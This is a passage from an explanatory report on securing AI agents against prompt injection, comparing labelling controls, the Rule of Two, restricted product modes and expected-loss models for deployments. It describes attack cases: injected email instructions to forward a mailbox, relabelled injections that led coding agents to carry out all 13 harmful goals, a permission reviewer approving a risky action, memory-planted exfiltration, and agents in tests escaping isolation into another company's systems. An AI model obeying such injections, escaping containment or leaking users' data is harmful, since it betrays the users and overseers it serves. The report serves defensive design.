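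*Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs actually influenced a tool call and drops the labels of the rest. With a small open model as the agent, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, with a miss rate of 3.9% per episode. Dropping labels makes the agent more useful, but the remaining labels may omit a real influence.

Two kinds of deliberate exception offer more control. Endorsement, which LLMbda uses, lets an agent act on an untrusted value, and declassification permits a particular release of confidential data. Ana might endorse the client's email after reading it, or declassify the budget's total so that Bob can see it. A person or a fixed policy has to authorize these exceptions, because letting the model endorse whatever it read would defeat the purpose of the labels.

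*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* illustrates the benefit of endorsement with an email containing a ten-item to-do list. The user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. However, any hostile instruction in the email also becomes trusted, so a careless endorsement can do more damage than carelessly approving one action. The paper's agent, Prudentia, can ask for endorsement but not for declassification, because whether to release private data depends too much on the situation.

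The paper also counted how many approvals different agents needed on AgentDojo. The results below are for o3-mini, an older OpenAI model.

| Agent | Approvals needed, all completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels, but no hidden data | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

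These results cast doubt on earlier estimates that such controls reduce task completion by up to 30%. Those estimates compared a protected agent that received no approvals with an unprotected agent that could take any action, as if a user had approved everything. In a product that would otherwise ask the user to approve every consequential action, labels reduce the number of interruptions.

### Tasks that no one can plan in advance

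*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) argues that agents can handle the vast majority of web tasks with a program written in advance. It makes an exception for requests such as completing all the action items in one's email, because the emails determine what the agent has to do.

Standard tests rarely require an agent to revise its plan as it works. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks do. They built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require replanning. Its web pages and emails also contain helpful instructions, such as one on a checkout page to log in first, so an agent can't succeed by ignoring every instruction it finds.

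The table compares some of the reported losses. The DRIFT control sets limits from an initial plan but can adjust them during the task. The AgentDojo figures come from *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* by Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), who ran the Progent test themselves and took the CaMeL result from CaMeL's developers.

| Control | Benchmark and model | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
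|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo under attack, o3 | 84% | 77% |
| CaMeL | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 53% | 0% |
| Progent | Part of AgentDojo under attack, Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | 27% |
| Progent | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 53% | 7% |
| Progent | AgentDyn, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 25% |
| DRIFT | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 53% | 30% |

CaMeL's score of zero partly reflects the design of AgentDyn, in which every task requires replanning. Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask for confirmation, which CaMeL would normally do when its policy doesn't allow an action. The score therefore shows that CaMeL can't do this kind of work unaided, but it doesn't show that CaMeL would fail at most of what users want. No attacks succeeded against CaMeL either, but this is weak evidence of security because it completed no tasks.

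Meta's SecAlign, which relies on training instead of outside enforcement, completed 55% of the AgentDyn tasks. Attacks succeeded against it 9.0% of the time, compared with 12% to 38% for three commercial models without defenses. Li and colleagues concluded that training may be the more practical defense. But they used a standard attack, and *The Attacker Moves Second* showed that such results reveal little about attackers who adapt.

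Two more comparisons favor defenses that don't restrict the agent's plan. On new test cases in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL let through 2.5% of attacks but completed only 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, a filter that uses a model to remove injections, let through 7.5% and completed 90%. In *INFUSE* (2026), Progent reduced task completion by 64–75% on three of four models, and neither Progent nor a CaMeL-style control measurably reduced attacks. *INFUSE* used its own adaptations of both systems, so its results may reflect how hard such controls are to adapt to a new setting more than how well the originals work.

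Sapien is a counterexample. Tiffany and colleagues report that it stayed within a few percent of an unrestricted agent's success rate across four models. When a user delegates part of the task to a to-do list, Sapien leaves part of the policy blank and fills it in after the agent has fetched the list, rather than giving blanket permission at the start. However, anyone who can edit the list can influence what that part of the policy allows.

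Outside controls also take computing power and engineering time. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as an undefended agent. When Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe tested Progent, it needed about 15 times as many model calls per task but reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to get around Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time, but the team tried just one such attack on one weak model.

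CaMeL also needs the format of every tool's output specified in advance, so developers must document each tool. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider this a modest, one-time job. Documentation can be harder for websites. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a system that drafts maps of what an agent can do on a site. Without human revision, the maps contained every necessary operation for only 18 of 25 tasks in one benchmark.

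Little evidence exists on how widely products use these designs. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* describes commercial agents, including OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot, as relying on people to confirm consequential actions. Those confirmations, along with Claude Code's permission rules and optional sandbox, limit what an agent can do, but unlike CaMeL, none of them tracks where each value came from.

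### Agents that escape their limits

Some critics expect capable agents to find weaknesses in whatever confines them. In 2026, OpenAI agents in internal tests, with some model-level safeguards disabled, escaped their isolation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the escape to incomplete mediation, because the controls restricted direct routes out but left indirect ones open. On this view, the incident shows that OpenAI implemented containment badly, but it doesn't show that containment can't work.

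Outside controls can be sound in principle and still fail in a particular system. Engineers can close a route around the controls once they know about it, but a capable agent can search for routes they missed. Training the agent to respect its limits makes such a search less likely, so it helps even when a separate program enforces those limits.

### Where the model's judgment still matters

Outside controls also depend on a trained model when the policy doesn't determine what to do. If Ana endorses the email with the to-do list, the controls treat an item that an attacker added like any other, and only the model might detect that it doesn't belong. The model is also the main protection against injections that only distort a summary. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers explicitly excluded these injections from its aims.

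Sapien uses a model as part of the control, by letting a policy ask it a yes-or-no question such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document. The text the model judges may come from an attacker, so the model's resistance to injection matters. Tiffany and colleagues describe this protection as best-effort.

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that outside controls are valuable even when they depend on a model or a person, because they replace open-ended judgments about hostile text with narrow questions and limited choices. An injection that fools Sapien's judge changes one answer about one email, whereas one that fools an unrestricted assistant can expose the whole mailbox.

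## How should a deployment be designed if the hierarchy is expected to fail?

David C of the NCSC recommends judging an agent by its worst case. If an agent calls tools based on a model's output, an injection could do as much harm as giving the attacker direct access to those tools, so the designer should consider what an attacker could do with them.

Ana's original email assistant can read, send and forward her mail. If the hierarchy failed, a stranger could use those tools to search years of her correspondence, write to colleagues in her name, and collect password reset emails for her other accounts. Better training would make this less likely but would not reduce the damage if it happened.

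### From the worst case to a list of paths

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, recommends tracing each path from untrusted text to a harmful action and identifying an independent control that limits the effect. A designer can do this in four steps:

1. List everything the agent reads that an outsider can influence, such as emails, attachments, web pages, and any notes the agent saved after reading them.
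2. List every action with consequences outside the conversation. Some of these look harmless, such as loading an image from a website, which sends that website a request.
3. For each action, work out which of the untrusted inputs could influence it.
4. Break each path by removing the input or the action, or guard it with a check that works even if the model obeys the attacker.

The guide also calls for identifying the agent's "maximum completed effect", the most serious thing it can do before someone or something else has to make a decision. An assistant that drafts replies for a person to send can do less than one that sends them itself. But the drafting assistant has read the customer records it used, and could disclose them by another route.

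Consequential actions need limits even when nobody is attacking. In one of OpenAI's examples, an invoice agent detects that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and amount may be permitted, but nobody authorized the agent to sign a contract. Requiring approval for every new commitment would stop the renewal, but a spending cap would not.

### Three ways to choose which paths to break

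The simplest test is whether one agent has the whole "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) advises people who combine tools from different sources never to give one agent all three. Removing any one of them prevents an injection from stealing data. External communication is the hardest to remove completely, because any tool that can make a web request can send data out. The test covers only data theft, so an agent that passes it might still follow an instruction in a hostile email to delete files.

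Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and covers more kinds of harm. It names three properties:

- **A:** the agent processes untrusted input.
- **B:** it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of A, B and C in one session. A task that needs all three needs supervision by a person or another reliable check. Meta applies the rule to an email assistant much like Ana's. Without A, the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, so Ana would have to handle messages from new customers herself. Without B, it works in a test environment with no real mail, which is safe but useless to her. Restricting C is the most practical choice. The assistant can then read all mail, but a person must check its drafts to anyone other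 than trusted recipients before they are sent.

An agent can also change configuration partway through a task. It might research a topic on the open web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

The Rule of Two still permits some attacks. A hijacked research agent with no private data can send spam, and an assistant that can't send anything can give its user a false summary. Meta acknowledges both gaps and warns that users may approve a request without reading it. The rule applies to each session separately, so the designer also has to treat anything saved from an earlier session as untrusted, because hostile text could otherwise enter a later session through the agent's memory.

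David C cites a stricter rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A stranger who emails Ana has no right to read her other mail, so an assistant that has read the stranger's email can't read her other mail either, even if it has no way to send anything. It could summarize the email but not check it against earlier correspondence.

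OpenAI's source-and-sink analysis is more flexible. A source is a way to influence the agent, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link. OpenAI aims to prevent potentially dangerous actions from happening silently or without appropriate safeguards, so the designer can keep both the source and the sink and add safeguards between them.

ChatGPT's Safe Url check guards one such path, the web addresses that ChatGPT loads. An address can contain a user's data, which the website receiving the request can record. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a separate crawler, with no access to users' conversations, builds an index of public web addresses. If the exact address is in the index, ChatGPT can load it automatically, because a public address is unlikely to contain this user's secrets. Otherwise,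 ChatGPT tries another website or warns the user before loading the address.

OpenAI chose this over a list of trusted websites because a trusted site may redirect the request to an untrusted one, and because a strict list would produce so many warnings that users might learn to ignore them. The index is incomplete, partly because some websites ask OpenAI not to catalogue them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* explains that ChatGPT asks for confirmation of every link to those sites. The check covers only leaks through the address itself, so it doesn't establish that the page is truthful or free of hostile instructions.

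| Method | What it is meant to stop | What it can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal trifecta | Theft of private data | Deleted files, unwanted payments, false summaries |
| Rule of Two | The most serious thefts and harmful actions | Spam, false summaries, careless approvals |
| Source-and-sink analysis | Misuse of any capability the designer has listed | Capabilities nobody listed, false summaries |

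A designer may not foresee every capability that an attacker could use. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* describes a demonstration by the security company Check Point in which ChatGPT retrieved email data from a victim's connected Gmail account and relayed it to an attacker through a covert channel. A designer who had guarded only links and outgoing messages could have missed that channel.

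### When the software applies the wrong label

Tracing paths also means following text through the agent's own software, which assigns the role labels. If the software puts a stranger's text under the user's label, even a model that follows the hierarchy perfectly will obey the stranger.

A coding agent's software builds a new input for the model whenever it starts a helper agent, resumes a saved goal or runs a scheduled task. Text that the agent first read in an ordinary file can then reappear as a user message, with nothing to indicate where it came from. *When Context Gets Root* found this problem in all six coding agents it tested, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

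The researchers set 13 harmful goals, such as stealing credentials or deleting a database, and allowed up to ten attempts at each. The table shows how many goals the attacks achieved at least once. The middle column gives the best result from three earlier kinds of injection, which left the hostile text under its correct label.

| Agent and model | Correct label | Relabeled as a user message |
|---|---|---|
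| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 | 13 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 | 13 |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 | 13 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 | 13 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 | 13 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 13 |

The two sets of attacks differed in wording as well as in labels, so the table alone doesn't isolate the effect of the label. But in a direct comparison, GPT-5.5 refused to start a malicious server when the request was in a file it read, and complied when the same request came as a user message.

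Automatic permission review, like that in Claude Code's auto mode, didn't stop the attacks, which again achieved all 13 goals in the three products that offer it. In one case the reviewer correctly rated the action as high risk, then approved it because the user seemed to have asked for it. The reviewer relied on the same false label as the model it was checking, so both layers failed.

The models still refused some privileged instructions that were harmful. In a further experiment, hostile text reached the even more privileged system level, and Claude Code refused all 13 goals when the harmful intent was obvious but carried out all 13 when it was hidden.

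More hierarchy training can't fix this, because the models were already obeying the labels they received. The software has to record the original source of each passage and keep that record whenever it copies the text. If an agent reads a stranger's email and then writes a task for another agent, that task should count as the stranger's text. A permission reviewer should treat a message as evidence of consent only if the user typed it.

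### Controls that work after the model has been fooled

OpenAI distinguishes enforced controls, such as a payment limit, from advisory checks, such as a second model that reviews the agent's plan. An advisory check should never be the only protection against an action that must not happen automatically. Enforced controls should sit as close as possible to the effect they limit. For instance, the payment system should enforce the payment limit because it can block a payment regardless of what the agent outputs.

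Credentials come first because they determine what a hijacked agent can reach. The guide recommends using short-lived credentials, each restricted to one task and one resource, and keeping longer-lived ones where the model can't read them. An agent that works for several people should act with the permissions of whoever made the request. Otherwise, a company assistant with access to every file could become a confused deputy and fetch salary records for an employee who isn't allowed to see them.

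A sandbox limits which files and programs the agent can use, and network rules limit where it can send data. OpenAI warns that the software running the agent may not provide this isolation, though companies sometimes assume it does. In Codex, a developer who turns on internet access can restrict it to chosen websites and to certain types of request.

Making actions reversible preserves more of the agent's usefulness. In another of the guide's examples, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the project contains injected instructions to install unapproved software and switch off a security test. The agent can propose changes but can't merge them into the product, and the project's rules block the unsafe ones. The injection might waste the agent's time, but its effects stop before they reach customers. This approach doesn't protect confidential data that the agent can read, because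 no one can reverse a disclosure.

Confirmation works best when reserved for a few important actions, because the testers in Anthropic's study rarely refused dangerous commands. The confirmation request should show the proposed effect and the destination, since users learn very little from the name of a familiar service. Designers also have to review tools again when the tools change. A connector that could only read data last month may be able to write it after an update, and two tools that are safe separately can make theft possible when one agent has both.

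Logs should record who started the task, what the agent did, where it sent data, which approvals it received and what changed as a result. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal one in progress. That helps less if the attacker has practiced on a private copy of the agent. When an incident happens, the security team has to stop the agent and revoke its credentials separately, because a credential the agent has passed to another service may still work after the agent stops.

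### Restricted modes in ChatGPT and Chrome

Some products now offer a ready-made set of these limits. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that restricts ChatGPT's connections to the outside world. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), it launched for organizations in February 2026 and began rolling out to personal accounts in June.

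As of early December, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page lists what users give up. ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, which may be out of date. It can't retrieve images from the web or download files for analysis, and Deep Research and agent mode don't work. Users can still upload files and generate images.

An administrator could overlook several gaps in the setting. It doesn't affect network access in Codex, and personal users can turn it off for a single chat. In company-managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically disable every connected app, so administrators have to choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises them not to let an app write data unless they are confident an attacker couldn't see the result.

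ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is designed to stop the last stage of data theft, but an injection in an uploaded file can still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer. Willison (2026) infers from the mode's existence that the default settings do not robustly protect against a determined data thief.

Even a deterministic restriction can be bypassed. Check Point found a way to steal chats from ChatGPT's desktop app despite Lockdown Mode, and OpenAI fixed the flaw on September 18, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass Exfiltrates Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that the researchers accessed the entire chat history. Complete mediation failed because the restriction did not cover one route out.

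Google's Chrome browser keeps its agent online but restricts it to websites relevant to the task. Each session has one list of sites the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also act, according to CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome*. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. Google Cloud describes the critic as partly inspired by CaMeL. The critic sees only a description of the action and no unfiltered web content, so a hostile page can't feed it instructions directly. After repeated vetoes, Chrome returns control to the user, according to 9to5Google.

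Chrome also asks the user for confirmation before the model makes a purchase, sends a message or signs in with a saved password, and the model can't read those passwords, according to Particle.news' *Google Details Layered Chrome Safeguards for Gemini's Agentic Browsing*.

If Ana used Chrome's agent to answer her email, the site lists would do little against the forwarding attack, because the attack needs only her webmail site, where the agent is allowed to act. She would depend on the critic, another learned safeguard, and on reading the confirmation before a message goes out.

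### What would have stopped eleven real attacks

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classifies eleven attacks on real products by the security principles they violated. Researchers demonstrated the attacks in 2024 and 2025, so the models have since changed, but the paper's proposed defenses mostly concern the software around the models.

| Principle | Attacks that violated it | A control that would have helped | Why it is difficult |
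|---|---|---|---|
| Control where information flows | All eleven | Inspect links written by Microsoft's Copilot for hidden private data | No one can list every safe web address |
| Grant the fewest permissions | Six: Copilot, Claude Code, the code editor Cursor, the coding agent Devin (twice), a computer-use agent | Restrict Cursor to the project's own folders | The files an agent needs vary by task |
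| Check every action | Three: Copilot, the chatbot DeepSeek, command-line tools | Remove control codes from a model's output before a terminal displays it | Output comes in many formats |
| Protect the controls from tampering | Two: ChatGPT's memory, the coding agent Amp | Prevent Amp from editing its own security settings | A person must approve legitimate changes |
| Allow for human error | Two: OpenAI's browser agent Operator, a computer-use agent | Ask before anything passes from a web page to a command terminal | Users have to judge what is safe |

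These counts are minimums, because the paper's descriptions of individual attacks mention a few violations that its summary omits. Most of the attacks violated two or more principles, so a designer often had more than one chance to stop them. In the attack on ChatGPT's memory, for example, a hostile document planted an instruction that made the app send all the user's later conversations to an attacker. Either keeping outsiders' text out of the memory or blocking requests to unknown servers would have prevented this.

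The paper describes many of its proposed defenses as incomplete or hard to build, so it doesn't show that deployers could easily have prevented all eleven.

### The email assistant, redesigned

Suppose Ana wants an assistant that summarizes new mail, finds information in old mail and handles routine replies. Its untrusted inputs are emails, attachments, linked pages and calendar invitations from outsiders. Its consequential actions are sending, forwarding and deleting mail, changing mailbox settings, making web requests and saving notes to memory.

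The redesign assumes that the model will sometimes obey a stranger. Ordinary software or the mail server enforces every control in the table.

| Control | What it prevents | What Ana loses |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model run, with no tools, summarizes each email from outside the company | One email reading the others or distorting their summaries | Summaries that draw on earlier correspondence |
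| For searches, the assistant gets a read-only credential that expires after an hour | Changes to mailbox settings, and long-term access if someone steals the credential | Help with organizing the mailbox |
| The mail server hides password resets and login codes from the assistant | Takeover of Ana's other accounts | Help with finding those codes |
| The assistant writes drafts, and the server sends only the exact version Ana approves | The forwarding attack, and changes after approval | Unattended replies |
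| It may send one fixed acknowledgment per sender per day without approval | Mass mailing, or private data in automatic replies | Personalized acknowledgments |
| It can propose deletions, which go to a trash folder for 30 days | Permanent loss of mail | Immediate deletion |
| It can open only web addresses in a public index, and it displays no outside images | Most leaks through web requests | Parcel tracking and other personal links |
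| Only Ana's own messages can add to its memory | Instructions that persist into later sessions | Automatic learning from her mail |

Suppose the stranger's email now tells the assistant to forward the inbox, and the model obeys. The run that reads the email has no tools and no access to other mail, so the worst it can do is return a false summary. If Ana later asks a question that makes the assistant open the same email, the assistant could gather private messages into a draft addressed to the stranger. The draft would not be sent unless Ana approved it, and the log would show which emails the assistant had read before writing it.

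The false-address attack is harder to stop because Ana has to notice the wrong address herself. The approval screen could highlight any address she has never written to or, with tracking like CaMeL's, any address that came from a stranger's email.

Of the remaining risks, false summaries depend most on the model's training. The stranger could pass the email off as an urgent invoice or lead Ana to think it needs no reply, and none of the controls would detect a problem. She can open the original before acting on anything important.

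Unattended replies are the largest loss. If Ana wanted them back, Meta's rule would let the assistant send mail freely in a session where it read only messages from trusted senders. That would suit scheduling among colleagues, provided the mail server could verify who had sent each message. An attacker who broke into a colleague's account could still write to the assistant as a trusted sender.

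## What failure rate can a deployment tolerate?

The failure rate a deployment can tolerate depends on how many attacks reach the model and how much harm each successful attack does. Ana's redesigned assistant might still give her a false summary occasionally, and she could reasonably accept that for the time it saves. A company whose agent pays invoices couldn't accept the same error rate.

### Expected loss

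A simple model multiplies four numbers:

Expected loss = N × h × s × L

An agent processes N inputs a month, such as emails or web pages. A fraction h of these inputs are hostile, each hostile input succeeds with probability s, and each success causes an average loss of L.

An operator can count N from its logs. Tests can estimate s, but only for attacks like those tested. L is easy to estimate for an agent that can only issue refunds up to a fixed amount, and hard for one that can leak documents. Measuring h is hardest, because an operator sees only the attacks that someone detects, and a successful attack can look like ordinary work.

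Suppose a question-answering bot and a payment agent each process 100,000 inputs a month. For both, 0.1% of inputs are hostile and 2% of the hostile ones succeed. The last two columns show two ways to improve the payment agent.

| | Question-answering bot | Payment agent | Payment agent, losses capped at $500 | Payment agent, model 100 times as robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile inputs a month | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
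| Successful attacks a month | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Loss per success | $5 | $50,000 | $500 | $50,000 |
| Expected monthly loss | $10 | $100,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Rearranging the formula gives the highest success rate that fits a monthly loss budget B:

s = B/(N × h × L)

With a budget of $1,000, the payment agent can tolerate an attack success rate of 0.02%. The bot would stay within the same budget even if every attack succeeded, since 100 successes would cost $500.

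The cap and the better model reduce the expected loss equally, but an engineer can check the cap by reading and testing a short piece of code. It would take about 15,000 independent test attacks without a success to show that s is below 0.02%. The cap also limits the loss better if the estimate of s is wrong. If someone found an attack that always worked, 100 hostile inputs a month would cost $50,000 with the cap and $5 million without it.

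The cap has to apply to the total loss from an attack, because a hijacked agent could otherwise make a hundred payments of $500. It also adds work, because a person must handle every legitimate payment above the limit. Some losses, such as the disclosure of a medical record, have no natural cap.

Even the bot's $5 may be too low. Microsoft gives the hypothetical example of a chief financial officer who asks an assistant to compare cloud suppliers. Someone has manipulated the assistant into favoring one of them, and the company commits millions to a contract based on its answer. L therefore depends on what people do with an agent's answers as well as on which tools the agent has.

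### Injections found in the wild

The 0.1% in these examples is an assumption, but researchers have begun to measure how common injections are on the public web. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for known injection phrases, checked the matches, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million.

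Adding two other sources brought the total to 15,387 injections, of which only 13 tried to extract confidential information. More than half (8,894) tried to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense. Thousands were defensive, written by site owners who wanted to keep their content out of AI systems or to detect automated visitors.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models asked to summarize the pages. Closed commercial models followed the injected instructions in 0.6% of runs and small open models in 4.2%. Models did so most often when the researchers reduced the page to plain text, which removes clues that a passage was never meant for human readers. These results don't show how often a full agent would take a harmful action, because the models only wrote summaries.

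If the payment agent faced eight hostile inputs per million and obeyed 0.6% of them, its expected loss would be about $240 a month instead of $100,000. Both numbers follow from their assumptions, so the formula is better for comparing designs than for forecasting losses.

The lower number is probably too optimistic for a payment agent. The search could only find known phrases and covered little content behind logins. A website can also show hostile text to AI agents while hiding it from an archive's crawler. Agents also don't visit pages at random. Injections were rarer on the most popular sites overall, but even among those, job listings and shopping sites had elevated rates.

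Estimates for email are rougher. Microsoft's Defender security service caught almost 10,000 injection attempts in four weeks (Touil, 2026, *Microsoft: 10,000 Email Prompt Injections in Four Weeks*). Microsoft screens an average of 5.2 billion emails a day (Microsoft, 2026), which would put the rate at one in 15 million. The true rate could be many times higher. Microsoft offers this detection only to customers on certain plans, so the count covers only a fraction of those emails, and it leaves out every attempt that Defender missed.

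Other searches have also found mostly unsophisticated attempts. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, examined the HTTP headers sent with 217 million web pages in a September 2026 crawl. Thirty sites had put injections in them, 22 of them as pranks. In its own search, Google found little sign that attackers were using the more advanced methods researchers had published.

However, Google counted 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, a pace that would triple the number in a year. It expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents become more valuable targets and automation makes attacks cheaper. Some signs of this have already appeared. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reported that the security company Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites, which suggested to its researchers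 that attackers were using organized tools. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that another company, Zscaler, had found sites trying to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing injection tools. An operator that estimated h last winter should estimate it again.

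### Four kinds of attacker

Attackers differ greatly in how many tries they get and how much they know, and an average over all hostile inputs hides those differences. A published success rate that is accurate for one attacker can be badly misleading for another.

In a mass attack, someone plants text on web pages for any agent that visits them, and gets roughly one try at each agent. The relevant figure is the single-try rate for indirect attacks, such as GPT-6 Astra's 0.21%. A rate for 15 or 100 tries would overstate the danger from any one page. A score that includes safeguards is misleading if the deployment doesn't have them. For example, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on, but the rate without it was 3.7%, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

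An attacker who has targeted one company will keep trying, so the share of inputs that are hostile is no longer useful for estimating losses. A better estimate multiplies the chance that someone mounts a serious attack, the chance that it eventually succeeds, and the resulting loss. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone targets the payment agent and could steal $1 million before anyone noticed. In Anthropic's coding test, a trained attacker succeeded at least once in 90% of scenarios within 200 tries. At that rate, the expected loss is $45,000 a year. Astra's single-try rate would give $105 a year. The two rates come from different models and settings, but most of the gap comes from counting only one try when the attacker has many.

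Few such attacks have come to light. In late 2026, researchers at Cato AI Labs disclosed three ways that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak work data without the recipient opening it. Microsoft had fixed all three by November 15, and the researchers knew of no real attacks that used them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Skilled people could therefore make a major product leak data even though criminals apparently weren't doing so.

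One explanation is that attackers weigh effort against reward, as Google points out, and have had easier ways to steal. A more robust model makes attacks harder, so it can reduce the number of attacks as well as the share that succeed. The simple formula leaves out this benefit of hierarchy training. But a low cap on losses also discourages attackers, because few would spend weeks on an attack that could earn them $500.

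**Insiders.** An employee who uses the agent has a user's authority, so indirect-injection scores don't apply. Direct-injection scores do apply if the employee tries to override the developer's limits, but single-attempt rates understate the risk because the employee can try every day. No published score applies if the insider can edit the developer's instructions or a record that the agent trusts, because even a model that follows the hierarchy perfectly will act on the edited text.

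Users can also give outsiders authority by accident. In tests by Andrews, Claude models running in Claude Code ignored instructions in a site's headers by default. When the user's prompt told them to follow the site's directions, the models obeyed the header instructions in seven of nine runs.

**Attackers with the model's weights.** Someone who has a copy of the model can test attacks on it without limit or detection, and can examine its internal workings to improve them. Every company that builds on an open-weight model faces this attacker, because anyone can download the model. The closest published figures are from *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which adaptive attacks designed around a particular defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses tested. Because this attacker can keep trying, a success rate measured over a fixed number of tries is of little use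 to the company. It is safer to set s to 1 and ask whether the company could bear the remaining loss.

### Why safety engineers' failure rates don't carry over

Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants also have to decide how often a safeguard may fail. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. The more a plant has to reduce a risk, the higher the level its safeguard must meet.

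| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure when needed, for a safeguard needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for one in frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose pressure in a tank rises dangerously once in ten years, and the owner will accept an explosion no more than once in 50,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in 5,000 times it is needed, which requires level 3.

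GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, or one in 2,000, so it seems to meet level 3 too. One problem with this comparison is that it doesn't account for how often an agent is attacked. At that rate, an agent that receives 100 hostile inputs a month would fail about once every 20 months.

The more important problem is that pressure in a tank doesn't rise because the shutdown valve has stuck. Let q(x) be the probability that a safeguard faces situation x, and f(x) its chance of failing there. Its overall failure rate is

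Σ q(x) f(x), summed over all situations x

In a chemical plant, physics and ordinary operations determine q, so engineers can estimate it from experience. But an attacker chooses q, and will put as much of it as possible on the situations where f is highest. If a model always fails on one input in 2,000 and never on the others, its failure rate is 0.05% for random inputs and 100% for an attacker who has found an input that fails. For the same reason, Willison rejects filters that catch 99% of attacks.

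IEC 61508 applies its numerical failure rates mainly to hardware that wears out or breaks at random. A software bug causes a failure every time its triggering conditions occur, so the standard instead prescribes development and testing methods for software, which become stricter at higher safety integrity levels. A model's weakness to a particular email is more like a software bug than a random hardware failure.

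Engineers use a different set of standards, IEC 62443, for deliberate attacks on industrial equipment. Its four security levels describe the attacker a system should withstand, from someone who causes a breach by accident to a highly motivated group with sophisticated methods and extensive resources. Agent designers can borrow the practice of defining the attacker and the principle that greater potential harm requires stronger protection, but they can't borrow the failure rates.

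### Catastrophic losses and harm to others

Expected loss can also be the same for very different risks. The uncapped payment agent loses $50,000 about twice a month. Another agent might have a one in 1,000 chance each month of an incident that costs $100 million. Both lose an average of $100,000 a month, but over five years the company running the second agent has about a 6% chance of a loss that could bankrupt it. Its operating record could not establish such a small probability in time to be useful, because showing with 95% confidence that the chance was below one in 1,000 a month would take about 250 years without an incident.

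For this kind of deployment, the maximum loss matters more than the average. The designer should first determine the largest loss the organization could survive, then set limits outside the model that keep the loss from any single attack below that amount. Comparing models by attack success rate makes sense only after those limits are in place. If such limits are impossible, the NCSC's advice to decline some uses applies.

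The formula can also leave out losses that fall on other people. The injections that Khodayari and colleagues found included 48 meant to make automated screening systems favor particular job candidates. If one works, a better applicant may lose the job and never find out why, while the employer barely notices. An email assistant holds messages from people who never agreed to let an AI system read them. A company that counts only its own losses will set L too low and accept a failure rate that the people at risk would reject.

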